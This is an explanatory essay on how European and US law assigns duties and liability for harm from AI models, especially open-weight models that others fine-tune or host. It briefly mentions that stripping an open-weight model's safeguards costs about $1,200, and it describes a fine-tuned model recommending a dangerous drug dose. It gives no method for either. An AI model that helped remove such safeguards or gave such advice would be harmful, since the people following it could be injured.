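The Grok case gives little reason to trust an operator to act on the harm it can see, but more reason to want an operator that governments can pressure. X reduced the harm for everyone by changing one system, and nobody can make a similar change to the thousands of deepfake generators that people have downloaded from Civitai.

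### Europe's rules for model developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies before anyone is harmed. It puts most of the duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is whoever develops such a model and places it on the European market. The duties depend on whether the model is open source and whether it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

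| Provider's duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

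A model counts as open source only if its developer publishes the weights and lets people use, change and share the model freely. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that shuts out the largest companies, as Llama's does, doesn't qualify.

The exemption probably doesn't cover the largest open-weight models. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights a model uses at each step, times the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at each step, so it would pass the threshold after about

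10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Alibaba trained its much smaller Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used a similar amount of data, it has the same duties in Europe as OpenAI. But it can't carry them out as well, because it doesn't see most of the incidents it would have to report.

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, with duties limited to the modification. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which buys about 9 × 10²⁰ operations if a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is nearly 4,000 times as high. It is presumably meant to exempt users such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write its notes, but it also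 exempts people who remove safeguards, the modification that worries safety researchers most.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, by up to 16 months, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

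### Europe's new product liability law

A fine goes to the government and does not compensate the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A death connected with an older product falls under the previous rules, which date from 1985.

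The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on someone's computer or in the cloud. In Europe, this largely settles the question that OpenAI and the families have been arguing over in San Francisco. A company could still argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in the software or information.

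If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A parent in Garcia's position would have a much better chance of seeing the final messages. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not the loss of a job offer because a model misjudged an application.

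The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the victim can sue the company but not the volunteers who wrote the software. But publishing weights for free doesn't automatically make the activity non-commercial. Moonshot sells access to the model whose weights it gives away, and a court might well treat both as one business.

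A proposed companion law would have made it easier to sue over carelessly built or used AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. People whose losses the directive doesn't cover still depend on each country's ordinary law.

### Reporting incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

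| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to report | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Would one user's death count? | Yes, if the AI system led to it | Only in narrow cases | Only in narrow cases |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

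The American laws mainly concern catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Developers must also report a death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights or from losing control of a model. Adam Raine's death and Grok's images would almost certainly not have fallen under either rule. The fines are also small for the companies concerned. California's maximum is $1 million, while the European maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue is $300 million.

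Neither state exempts open-weight models. A developer that monitors a hosted model closely could therefore report far more than one that publishes its weights, and so look worse. Regulators would have to judge each company's reports against what it could see.

California keeps most of these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A regulator could use the reports to notice a problem that affects several companies, but a family preparing a lawsuit couldn't.

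In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws like these in court. The order itself did not cancel either state's rules, because an executive order can't repeal a state law and it would take a court or Congress to override one.

### One injury and three ways to run the model

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on posts from a health forum, and the altered model recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. Anna, who lives in Germany, follows the advice and spends a month in hospital. Assume the new directive applies.

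| | The developer hosts the model | Another company hosts it | Someone runs it at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who fine-tuned it | A small health-app firm | The same firm | Anna's brother |
| Who has the records | The firm and the developer | The firm and the host | Her brother |
| Most promising defendant | The firm or the developer | The firm | Her brother |
| Claim against the original developer | Good if its model was defective | Possible | Weak |

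If the developer hosts the model, Anna can sue the firm as the maker of the app and the developer as the maker of a defective component. The firm's contract with the developer can't take away her rights. If both are liable, she can collect full damages from either one, which matters if the firm is nearly bankrupt. The developer would argue that its model gave safe advice until the firm retrained it, but the developer sold the fine-tuning service and could have tested the result. A court can also order the developer to produce the training examples.

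If another company hosts the model, the firm is still the obvious defendant. The host's position is less clear. A company that sells access to a ready-made model looks like a component supplier, but one that only rents out a server does not. The original developer may be liable if it published the weights commercially and they already contained the fault, but it can avoid liability by showing that the fault probably arose afterwards.

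If her brother runs the model at home, Anna can sue him for carelessness under ordinary German law, but he may have little money and she may not want to sue him. The product liability rules are meant for businesses, so they don't apply to him. To win against the developer, she would have to show which model her brother started with and that its defect existed before he altered it. She might also have to show that the developer published the weights as part of a business. All the evidence may be on her brother's computer, or he may have deleted it.

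Regulators couldn't fine Anna's brother under the AI Act, because it doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for private purposes, and his fine-tuning would be far too small to make him a provider. They could fine the original developer in any of the three cases, but only for neglecting its own duties under the Act, such as testing a model with systemic risk, and not for Anna's injury itself.

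In California, a separate law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't stop the original developer from blaming Anna's brother.

### Should the original developer pay?

One argument for making the developer pay for harm from models run at home is that it could foresee the harm, since everybody in the industry knows that people fine-tune open-weight models and remove their safeguards. Before release, the developer can fine-tune the model itself to see how dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or filter its training data. After release, nobody else can do this for every copy. The developer also gains customers and influence by publishing the model, while a victim like Anna may get nothing if she can sue only her brother. And if companies are liable for models they host but not for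 models they publish, they have a reason to give up the ability to see and stop harm.

The first argument against holding the developer liable is that Anna's brother chose the forum posts, and the developer couldn't see them, test the resulting model or switch it off. Courts are usually reluctant to blame a manufacturer for what an independent adult does to its product. A model can also be altered in a practically unlimited number of ways, so an insurer would find the risk very hard to price. Large companies might pay the premiums, but universities and volunteers would probably stop publishing weights, and other people would lose the privacy and independence that open weights give them.

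It matters a great deal whether the developer would be liable only for harm caused by its carelessness (negligence) or for all harm (strict liability). Suppose it expects altered copies of its model to cause €10 million of injuries, and filtering the training data would cost €2 million and prevent €3 million of those injuries. A developer that skips the filtering is careless by the usual economic test, because the filtering costs less than the harm it prevents. If the developer does filter the data, €7 million of injuries remain. The victims bear that loss under a negligence rule, and the developer bears it under strict liability. A company that earns €100 million from hosting the same model could afford the €7 million, but a university couldn't.

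Negligence seems the better rule for models that people alter and run at home. It gives developers a reason to test and filter before release, the only time they can, without making them liable for everything strangers do later. But courts would have to decide what a careful developer does while researchers still disagree about which safeguards survive fine-tuning. A legislature could set a minimum standard, such as testing a fine-tuned version before publication, and a compensation fund could help people like Anna when nobody was careless.

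Neither rule would have much effect on a developer with no money or offices in the victim's country. A German court could order a Chinese company to pay Anna, but she might never collect. If only European and American developers had to pay, they would publish less, and her brother could download a Chinese model instead.
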